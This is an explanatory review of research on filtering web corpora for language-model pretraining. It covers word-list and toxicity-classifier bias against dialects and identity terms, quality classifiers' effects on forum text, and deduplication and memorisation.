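The auditors measured how strongly mentions of 22 groups of identity terms, such as "Muslims" and "African Americans", were associated with a document's removal. The association was strongest for words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". The auditors then read a random sample of 50 removed documents. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and the figure for "gay" was 36%. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

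The sample is small. If the auditors read 50 documents for each word, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for "lesbian" and 13 for "gay". By these figures, most of the removed pages with these words were offensive or sexual, as the list's users would have hoped. But an error rate between a fifth and a third is high for a filter that deletes pages without human review.

The list also affected how T5, the Google model that C4 was made to train, divides up words. Google built the model's vocabulary from the cleaned corpus, in which the listed words no longer appeared, so T5 splits "sex" into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

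### Removal by dialect

The audit's best-known result is that the list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English and 7.2% of those labelled as "other".

These labels are much less certain than the percentages imply. They came from a model that other researchers trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places where people posted them. The model learned which words are common in tweets from areas with different racial make-ups. It has no information about who wrote a text, and it was trained on very short messages, whereas the average document in C4 has over 400 tokens. The auditors also gave each document only one label, even though a forum page may have twenty writers.

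The dialect labels and the removals may also depend on the same words. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used the same dialect model and gave "ass" and a reclaimed form of the n-word as markers of African American English. Both are on C4's list. A page could therefore get its dialect label from the same word that got it deleted, which would raise the 42% removal rate. The list still removes such writing, but the rate for everything that speakers of the dialect write could be much lower.

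African American English was already scarce before the word list was applied. It accounts for 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus, compared with 97.8% for White-aligned English. Given the 42% removal rate, its share before the list was about 0.11%. This figure is approximate because the audit's removal rates by dialect do not quite add up to the 8% overall rate implied by its corpus sizes. Most of the shortage must have other causes, such as what people put on websites, C4's earlier rules, or the model's failure to recognise the dialect in longer text.

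The auditors recommended against using word lists to build web corpora. They also warned that models trained on corpora filtered this way would do worse on text from and about minorities. This seems likely, but they did not train models to test it.

### What the list let through

In 2023, *Washington Post* journalists examined which websites had supplied C4's text. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound* describes their method. The Allen Institute for AI, which had re-created the corpus, gave them a list of all 15.7 million domains in it. The domain names alone contained so many slurs and obscenities that the journalists spent days checking them and masking words for readers.

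According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, the sites included the white supremacist forum Stormfront, which ranked 27,505th, as well as 4chan and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organising harassment. The amounts were small. Kiwi Farms, for example, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, or about 62,000, which is roughly 150 pages of average length. This mainly shows that a page from a very hostile forum can pass if it contains no listed word.

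The journalists also found 72,000 uses of "swastika". Orr points out that the word is on the list, so no page containing it should have survived. Perhaps the re-created corpus used a different version of the list.

A later audit, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), measured hateful text directly by having OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The model had to distinguish "toxic" pages, which promote something harmful, from "topical" ones, which only discuss it. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of the Common Crawl sample but 0.5% of the C4 sample. Toxic pages about hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4.

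C4 has fewer hateful pages than the raw crawl only because it has fewer pages of every kind. Its filters were quite effective against pornography, but they removed hateful pages at no higher a rate than ordinary ones. This is to be expected, since the word list was first made to keep embarrassing words out of an image search.

The difference between 0.2% and 0.3% is too small to mean much. On 491 expert-labelled pages, GPT-4 Omni found only 61% of the toxic pages about hate and violence, and 27% of the pages it put in that category did not belong there. Many of its errors involved news reports that described hateful acts without endorsing them. C4 also differs from the Common Crawl sample in its other filters, so the difference cannot be attributed to the word list alone.

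Clean prose can also treat groups unequally. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* tested UnifiedQA, a model built on T5, with 294,000 questions. Each question named people from two ethnic groups and asked, for example, which was the bad driver. The model associated "Jewish" with the favourable answer 67% of the time and "Arab" 37% of the time. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and close to zero in Al Jazeera's. No word list would have removed a gap like the one in the *New York Times* articles, though the paper does not show that the text caused the model's bias.

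### Address blocklists and excluded forums

RefinedWeb's developers chose to identify adult sites with a blocklist of addresses because they thought that word lists and classifiers would delete too much harmless text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that fewer than 100 of the domains they checked were on the blocklist by mistake, but these accounted for a significant part of everything the list removed, since some had thousands of pages. The developers inspected only domains with more than 4,000 matches in their sample, so they would have missed a wrongly listed forum with 3,000 pages in that sample.

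Few of the list's entries concern hostility. Its maintainers intended it for universities, and only 390 of its 4.6 million entries are in the category for hate and racism, while another 244 are chat sites.

The developers also looked for suspicious words in page addresses. A single whole word such as "porn" was enough to block a page, but they required two matches for milder words such as "sex" to avoid blocking medical and legal sites. They did not search for "ass" inside longer words because it would have matched "Massachusetts".

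RefinedWeb leaves out all pages from Reddit, Stack Exchange, Hacker News and Wikipedia to avoid duplicates. Its developers regarded these sites as good sources that other people had already collected into separate corpora. Anyone who trains a model on RefinedWeb alone therefore trains it without some of the largest English-language forums.

Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, blocked every page of 5ch, a very large anonymous forum. The same short list of rules also blocks Wikipedia. They explain that they planned to add Wikipedia from another source, but give no reason for blocking 5ch.

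They also used a list of banned expressions to block whole sites. They blocked a site if more than 0.5% of its pages contained a banned expression, or if more than 0.1% mentioned a dating site by name. A forum of 10,000 pages would be blocked if 51 of them contained a banned expression. They acknowledged that this blocked many harmless sites, but accepted that to catch more harmful ones.

Together, the site rules removed 6.7% of the remaining pages and 11.5% of the characters. The removed pages were on average about 1.8 times as long as the kept ones. The totals do not show how many of the removed pages came from 5ch or other forums.

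### Dialect, slurs and identity terms in toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier can in principle tell an insult from a medical article that uses the same word, but it learns from people's ratings, including their mistakes. Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. In both, the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to have labelled it "offensive" or "abusive".

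They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second classifier's rates for wrongly applying the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier also marked 7.9% of offensive or hateful tweets in White-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

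If a filter deletes a thread because of its worst post, and errors are independent and occur at the first classifier's rates, it would delete a harmless thread of ten posts 61% of the time in White-aligned English and 99.8% of the time in African American English. Real rates should be lower for both dialects, because those tweets came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so even the harmless ones often contained suspicious words.

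Google's Perspective API had the same problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95%. Including a reclaimed slur in a friendly greeting raised its score from 7% to 90%.

Raters are part of the reason toxicity classifiers are biased against African American English. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, three-quarters of them White, whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the average answer was 0.55. It fell to 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect or the writer's likely race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, cites a later study in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language.

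Names for groups of people cause similar errors. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes how a classifier learned to treat the word "gay" as toxic because its training data used the word mostly as an insult. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the effect persisted in toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, but the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. A filter with a cutoff between those scores would delete only the sentence about the Muslim man.

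Ghimire also ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects. The average score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. But the median for African American English was only about 0.05, so most of the tweets scored low and a minority scored very high. A filter that averages scores over a thread would therefore remove less African American English than one that scores a thread by its worst post.

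This test has two weaknesses. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, which cannot be entirely true, and used dialect labels from the same tweet-trained model as the other studies. Sap and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by also testing tweets from people who had stated their own race. Their first classifier was still 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its writer was African American.

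Better raters may not solve the problem of reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female volunteers to judge 100 texts for each of three slurs aimed at their own group. The volunteers hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Perspective's scores matched their judgements poorly. For two of the three slurs, the match was closer when the volunteers imagined that the writer was an outsider.

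The study collected only 21 completed sets of ratings, from people recruited through AI research groups. But the problem it describes would be worse in a web crawl, where a filter usually has no information about who wrote a post or to whom. If members of a group disagree about whether a post is hateful, no cutoff will match all of their judgments.

### Classifiers compared with word lists

A biased classifier may still be better than a word list. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, come closest to testing this. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl, found the names of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and applied several filters to the sentences containing those names. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised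 countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

| People mentioned | C4's word list | Perspective, cutoff 0.8 | fastText classifier | profanity-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 0.11% | 0.3% | 0.21% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 0.13% | 0.9% | 0.89% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% | 0.11% | 0.3% | 0.22% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% | 0.11% | 0.7% | 0.52% |

Each of the three classifiers removed much less than the list did for every group, but two of them had larger relative gaps between groups. The list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men, compared with three times as often for the fastText classifier and over four times as often for profanity-check. These gaps arose partly because the filters often removed mentions of pornographic actresses. Perspective, the third classifier, treated the groups almost equally but removed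 hardly anything.

The classifiers also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so switching from one to the other produces a substantially different corpus.

A filter that removes little may be missing text it should remove. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on their 491 expert-labelled pages, splitting each page into pieces of 500 characters and using the highest score. 80% of the pages Perspective flagged were toxic, but it found only 51% of the toxic pages. The test was somewhat unfair because it included misinformation and instructions for crime, which Perspective was not built to detect. On a separate set of sentences about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, it still found only 55%.

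Classifiers seem better than word lists for filtering forum pages. They delete less text that merely mentions sex or medicine, they can catch insults made of ordinary words, and developers can adjust the cutoff. This advantage is unproven, because Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check whether the removed sentences were harmful, and they applied C4's list to sentences, whereas C4 applied it to whole pages. A classifier with a low cutoff that judges a thread by its worst post could easily delete more than a word list does. Both methods carry a real risk of wrongly deleting posts written in African American English.

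### Word lists in recent corpora

Some recent corpora still use word lists, but few well-documented ones delete a page because of a single word. Okazaki and colleagues deleted a page only if banned expressions made up more than 5% of its characters, and an ordinary argument with some swearing would fall well below that limit. RefinedWeb's developers checked only page addresses for listed words, and the final version of FLUX has no bad-words filter.

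It is hard to say how common word lists are at the leading companies. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports do not mention filtering for harmful text. In its report on the Gemma models, Google mentions "heuristics" and classifiers but does not say whether the heuristics include a word list.

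Developers can also inherit a word list by reusing a corpus that somebody else filtered. According to Gizmodo, C4 supplied 15% of the pretraining data for LLaMA. Meta introduced that model in February 2023, almost four years after the crawl that Google's engineers used to make C4.

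## Audits of quality classifiers

Unlike word lists and toxicity classifiers, which start from text that developers want to remove, a quality classifier starts from text they want more of. Its effect on a forum therefore depends on which examples of good writing they choose. The table compares the two classifiers described earlier with older filters that *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reproduced.

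| Standard of quality | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model |
| Pages linked from Reddit | The Pile, an open corpus |
| Pages that Wikipedia articles cite | LLaMA |
| Text that a small model of Wikipedia's wording predicts well | CCNet, a set of tools for cleaning Common Crawl |
| Text that resembles a school lesson | FineWeb-Edu |
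| Synthetic assistant answers and popular Reddit explanations | DCLM |

"Pages linked from Reddit" are pages on other websites that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, not Reddit discussions. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined an open copy of this collection and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The largest sources were the BBC and the *Guardian*. Developers thus used a forum's votes to find news articles but left out the forum's discussions of them. Of the standards in the table, only DCLM's deliberately includes forum posts.

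### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published description. They trained a linear classifier on words and word pairs to separate 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of Common Crawl. The classifier classified new text correctly 91.7% of the time.

The researchers then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are a similar kind of publication everywhere, and the researchers could use each school's ZIP code to look up census data about the area. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1 but are given here as points out of 100.

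Larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by one point for every 14-point increase in the percentage of people living in urban areas, or 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees. Doubling local home values also added about one point. By the study's figures, a school in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees, would score about 11 points more than one in an entirely rural county, in an area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

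Together, the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you", lowered the score by 5.

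Nearly every forum thread contains "I" or "you" and would receive this penalty, though a long thread's length might offset it. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to social media, and a school opinion column is only loosely similar to a forum post.

The study also compared the classifier's scores with fact-checkers' ratings of news outlets. Scores for 9,900 articles from outlets rated reliable did not differ significantly from scores for 7,700 articles from outlets rated unreliable (p = 0.085). A test on that many articles would probably have detected a large difference. One article that blamed "government psy-ops" for belief in the pandemic, from an outlet rated unreliable, scored 98.

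The results were similar for 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12) but varied widely with the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 74 points, while essays on whether to travel with a tour guide averaged 5. Test takers tended to answer the travel question from personal experience, as many people do when they argue on forums.

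### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

Lucy and colleagues tested a wider range of filters on a much larger set of writers. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots for websites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million, about a quarter of which belonged to individuals. They used each "about" page to identify the site's subject, its location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation or other social role. Then they applied ten filters to one other randomly chosen page from each site. Five of the filters scored pages by how closely they resembled text considered high quality, one applied Gopher's rules, and four checked whether the text was English.

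The table gives results for the five scoring filters. "Kept" is the share of pages that would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages. "Removed" is the share that would be lost if a developer deleted only the lowest-scoring tenth. A filter that favored no type of page would give 10% in every cell.

| Standard of quality | Topic most kept | Topic most removed | Role most kept | Role most removed |
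|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit links | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages Wikipedia cites | News, 28% | Personal blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia articles | Research, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
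| Wikipedia's wording | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |

Quality classifiers give higher scores to pages that resemble the examples they were trained on. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia score news sites highly, while the one trained on Wikipedia articles scores pages about research, film and music highly. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers act as topic filters. A home inspector's page can fail just because few encyclopedia articles or popular news stories are about inspecting homes. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also tended to score higher, but the correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.23.

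Gopher's filtering rules, which are not learned from examples, also removed some kinds of pages more often than others. They removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but 19% from legal sites, and 42% of jewellery designers' pages but 16% of counsellors' pages. They most often removed a page because it was too short.

Removal rates under Gopher's rules ranged from 26% of pages in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. The English checks produced larger regional differences. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages repeated their text in another language or switched between languages, and others were in English but full of local names. A forum whose members mix English with another language could lose whole threads to these checks.

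The GPT-3-style filter placed 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, but only 8% of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected organisations to score higher because they can afford editors. Personal blogs were overrepresented at both ends of the filter's scale, with 16% in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth. The filter therefore doesn't reject informal writing as a whole, though it may penalise some features of it.

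This study provides little direct evidence about forums. Many forums have no "about" page, and the ones that exist describe the site's owner rather than the thousands of people who post there. The study also samples one random page per website, so a forum with a million threads counts as much as a plumber's website.

### Forum pages under the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers

Wettig and colleagues directly measured how quality classifiers affect forum text. They had a large Llama model sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained small classifiers to copy its decisions and used these to label their whole 200-billion-token corpus. One format combines discussion forums with comment sections, and another covers sites with an explicit question-and-answer layout, such as Stack Exchange. They then used each of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to select about 30 billion of the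 highest-scoring tokens, and compared the mix of formats before and after.

| Format | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forums and comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
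| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier roughly halves the share of discussion pages, while DCLM's increases it by half. Both increase the share of question-and-answer pages, and DCLM's more than triples it. These shifts are consistent with the examples used to train DCLM's classifier and the rating scale used to train FineWeb-Edu's.

Forum text can make up a larger share of the selected data even when most of it is deleted. The selection kept about 15% of all tokens. The shares in the table imply that FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 8% of the text from discussion forums and comment sections, while DCLM's kept about 22%. For question-and-answer forums, they kept about 22% and nearly 50%. A discussion page is therefore more likely than an average web page to pass DCLM's classifier, but that classifier still deleted more than three-quarters of discussion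 text.

A thread's subject also affects whether it survives filtering. Politics rose from 7.9% of the corpus to 12.4% under DCLM's classifier, but only to 8.5% under FineWeb-Edu's. Pages about games fell from 3.0% to 0.6% under FineWeb-Edu's and rose to 4.7% under DCLM's. Pages about family, friends and relationships fell from 4.8% to 1.3% under FineWeb-Edu's but hardly changed under DCLM's. Advice about a difficult landlord or a failing marriage is thus much more likely to survive DCLM's filter than FineWeb-Edu's.

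Wettig and colleagues found that random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as each classifier's selection reproduced 84% of the average benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. More of the gain from DCLM's classifier seems to come from which pages it selects within each topic and format.

The study puts forum threads and comments under articles in one category, so it is unclear whether DCLM's classifier favours one or both. Each page also receives only one format, even if it contains both an article and its comments. The small format classifier agreed with the large model on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident, and would presumably agree less often on the others. The study did not score hostility, so the surviving discussions could be the civil ones or the ones that look most like explanations.

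Question-and-answer pages may have become more common partly because the DCLM classifier favours text that resembles the tests researchers use on models. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the classifier placed every sampled question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only the top 5%, any copies of those questions that have leaked onto the web become about 20 times as common in the training data. Higher test scores after such filtering may therefore partly reflect leaked questions.

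### Good examples and bad text

It is natural to assume that these filters select pages resembling their good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. Suppose g is how common a kind of text is among the good examples and w is how common it is in the crawl. An ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both gives that text the score

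g / (g + w).

The score depends on the ratio of g to w. In a hypothetical case, ordinary discussion is 10% of the good examples (g) and 8% of the crawl (w), so it scores 0.56. Neatly numbered explanations are 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the crawl, so they score 0.95. The explanations score far higher even though discussion is five times as common among the good examples. Forum prose is at a disadvantage partly because it is so common on the web.

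Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on increasingly strictly filtered text. With most sets of good examples, stricter filtering improved the models' answers to test questions, but beyond some point it made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The researchers conclude that the filters help mainly by removing bad text.

They also tested whether the scores measure something like cleanliness. When they scrambled the word order in some documents, models trained on cleaner mixtures generally did better even on dirtier ones. Models trained on high-scoring pages did not generally do better on low-scoring pages. They interpret the scores as closer to a measure of style or subject. A classifier can therefore be useful for discarding junk but unreliable for deciding which of two readable threads contains the better argument.

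### The effect of Wikipedia style

A direct test of style would change how a page is written but not what it says. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) attempted this by asking a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

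The average score on FineWeb-Edu's scale of 0 to 5 rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from the two Nvidia classifiers rose more, by 0.43 and 0.41 points. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of documents moved from rejection to acceptance. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the paper gives 7% in its summary and 6% in its results.

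An extra 6% of documents would be a large addition for a filter this strict, since FineWeb-Edu contains about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, though shares of tokens and documents are not quite comparable. However, most rejected documents stayed rejected. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores and keeps pages that reach 3, so a page at 2.3 would pass after an average rise, but one at 2.0 would not.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz present this as a way for poor content to get through. The same result implies that good content can be filtered out because of how it is written. A forum post that soundly explains why rents fell near a new station may score lower than an encyclopedic paragraph containing the same facts.

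The experiment does not isolate style perfectly. A language model that rewrites a messy page is likely to put its points in order and may add or drop some. FineWeb-Edu's scale explicitly rewards coherence, so part of the increase could reflect a real improvement in the text. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting was noisy, and they give no separate result for forums.

The researchers traced some of the problem to the Llama ratings used to train the classifier. Human raters following the same instructions scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

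The classifier can also process only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Unless a developer splits up the page, the score of the 2,300-word rent thread would depend on about the first sixth of it. An insult or an advertisement near the top could affect the score more than several careful arguments near the end.

### Unequal removal and bias

A filter can remove a larger share of one group's text without being biased against that group, because groups put different things online. An audit therefore needs more evidence than a difference in removal rates to show bias. Suppose a filter removes 40% of product listings and 20% of articles, regardless of who wrote them. If listings make up half of one region's pages and a tenth of another's, and the rest are articles, the filter removes 30% of the first region's pages and 22% of the second's.

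Lucy and colleagues found that 29.2% of websites from Eastern Asia fell into a single group about industrial products and equipment, which many of the filters scored low. They read 20 random pages from heavily removed groups and found that those with low English scores mainly listed products or their specifications, and had probably relied on pictures that text extraction removes. Leaving out most of these pages would do little harm to a language model.

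The researchers then compared how strongly topic, region, ownership and page length were related to the quality scores. For the GPT-3-style filter, the average scores of news sites and cleaning or repair firms were almost one standard deviation apart, while no region differed from Africa, the baseline, by more than about 0.1 standard deviations. All these features together explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in the five quality scores, so knowing who runs a website is a poor guide to whether a quality filter will keep its pages.

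Some of the school newspaper articles also scored low for defensible reasons. One of the lowest-scoring articles was a short interview in which a graduating student recalled a "crazy, obnoxious and silly" English class and advised younger pupils to drink coffee. One of the highest-scoring was a report on football player Colin Kaepernick's advertisement for Nike. A developer who wants a model to learn facts about the world could reasonably prefer the Kaepernick report.

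The evidence on race and politics is harder to interpret. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of schools to their analysis, the percentage of Black students had no significant effect. But they had already controlled for local wealth and education, and racial inequality may affect scores partly through those. When they instead added the 2016 Republican vote, a county that voted entirely Republican would have scored 11 points lower than one with no Republican votes, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant. These factors overlap so much that their effects cannot be separated with this data. The researchers thought wealth and geography were more plausible causes than parents' politics.

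Controlling for topic can also hide a real loss. The classifier trained on Wikipedia put 20% of pages by women who called themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth, twice the expected share. Even if these pages scored low because they are about children and home life, and not because of who wrote them, the filtered corpus contains less of what these women know. That may not matter for a model meant to solve physics problems, but it matters for an assistant that answers parents' questions.

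Comparisons that hold content or merit roughly constant give better evidence of unfairness. The rewritten documents scored higher although they were supposed to contain the same information, and exam essays with good grades scored barely higher than those with bad ones. Neither experiment compared social groups. But if a classifier scores text higher just for its encyclopedic style, the filter will remove some good text by people who write informally along with the bad, even if nothing in it refers to them.

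## Spam and repeated text in corpora and in trained models

Much spam is the same text posted in many places, so developers can find it by counting copies, without a word list or classifier. But forum users also copy text for good reasons, and developers cannot tell from the count alone which copies are spam.

### How much text is duplicated

C4's developers removed repeated passages of three sentences, but much repetition remained. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found that 3.04% of C4's pages were near-copies of other pages, and that 7.18% of its tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that were repeated word for word. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figures were 13.63% and 19.4%, partly because many sites publish the same article.

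Most groups of near-duplicate pages in C4 contained two pages, but the largest contained 250,933. Software had generated much of this text, changing only a place, product or date each time. One 61-word passage about wedding ideas occurred 61,036 times. It is two sentences long, so C4's rule for removing repeated three-sentence spans would miss it wherever the sentences around it differed.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues counted exact copies in ten corpora for *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, were duplicates. In The Pile, over 60% were, mainly because its developers had deliberately included some sources several times.

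Forum software produces some of the most repeated text on the web. In OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, the most common duplicate was a notice that forums typically show to logged-out visitors, which begins "In order to login you must be registered". It occurred 1.8 million times, or about once every 240 documents. OSCAR also contained many near-copies of the help pages for phpBB, a popular forum program. *The Pile* (2021) reports that a line asking visitors to "select the forum that you want to visit" occurred about 180,000 times in Common Crawl. These figures cover only text that the software adds to a page, not signatures or copied posts.

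Counting copies also misses some spam. Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicates in C4, but they did find large collections of technically unique pages that listed the same keywords in different orders, probably to attract search engines.

Even after developers remove near-copies of whole pages, a lot of repetition remains in the pages they keep. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this line by line in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the remaining text, lines with two to four copies made up 21.8%, and lines with more than 20 copies made up 11.1%.

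### Memorised text and wasted computing

Repeated text in training data makes a model more likely to reproduce that data verbatim. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* tested this with three models of 1.5 billion parameters. The first was trained on the original C4, the second on a version without near-copies of pages, and the third on a version without repeated 50-token passages. Each model produced 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the first model's output, 1.926% of the tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figures for the second and third were 0.189% and 0.138%.

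Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text, and sometimes made them better, but it did not end memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same three models and suggests that some memorisation persists because every practical deduplication method misses some copies.

The 2021 paper also warns that some repeated text is worth memorising, such as a public figure's words, and that deleting repeated passages may remove a text's attribution and leave the rest. In a forum reply, the deleted part could be the line naming the person quoted.

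Repetition also wastes computing power. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on text that was 90% new and 10% repeated. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the repeated text was a set equal to 0.1% of the training data, seen 100 times. It then predicted new text about as well as a model with 340 million parameters.

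A larger set repeated a few times and a tiny set repeated thousands of times both did less harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when a model can memorise the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity.

The damage was greatest in copying, the skill of continuing a passage that has already occurred in the same text. With 3% of tokens repeated, models performed overall like models up to 1.15 times smaller, but on copying they could perform as badly as models three times smaller. The researchers linked this to damaged induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict the next one. A model probably needs this copying skill to follow a thread in which people quote each other, though the study did not test forum text.

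In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and trained the larger ones for longer. At 344 million parameters, their largest size, the worst repetition left the model no better than one trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the computing. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model of 34 million parameters to about 155 for the largest. Extrapolating their formula for this trend gives about eight repeats for a model of 7 billion parameters, but that is 20 times larger than any model they trained, and they warn against taking the formula literally for very large models.

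According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), pages that express the same meaning in different words have increasingly similar effects on training as models become more capable. If forty people on a forum give the same advice in their own words, a large model may treat most of their posts as repetition and learn little from them, and a method that compares wording will not find the overlap.

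### Why removing every copy can make a corpus worse

FineWeb's developers found that removing as many copies as possible did not work well, although these results suggest doing so. Penedo and colleagues started with the newest of their 96 crawls and worked backwards, deleting pages that matched a page in a newer crawl. In the oldest crawls, this removed as much as 90% of the text that had passed the earlier filters. Across all the crawls, 4 trillion tokens remained, but a model trained on a sample of them did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

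Researchers trained two models on text from a crawl of late 2013, one on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept and the other on text that it had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. When the researchers looked at the kept text, they found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting than in the removed text.

The order of deduplication probably explains much of this. If a good page stayed online for years, a newer crawl also contained it, so the 2013 copy was deleted. The pages left from 2013 were mostly ones that had since disappeared or changed. The good pages were still in the corpus, but only once each, so they made up a smaller share of it.

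Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

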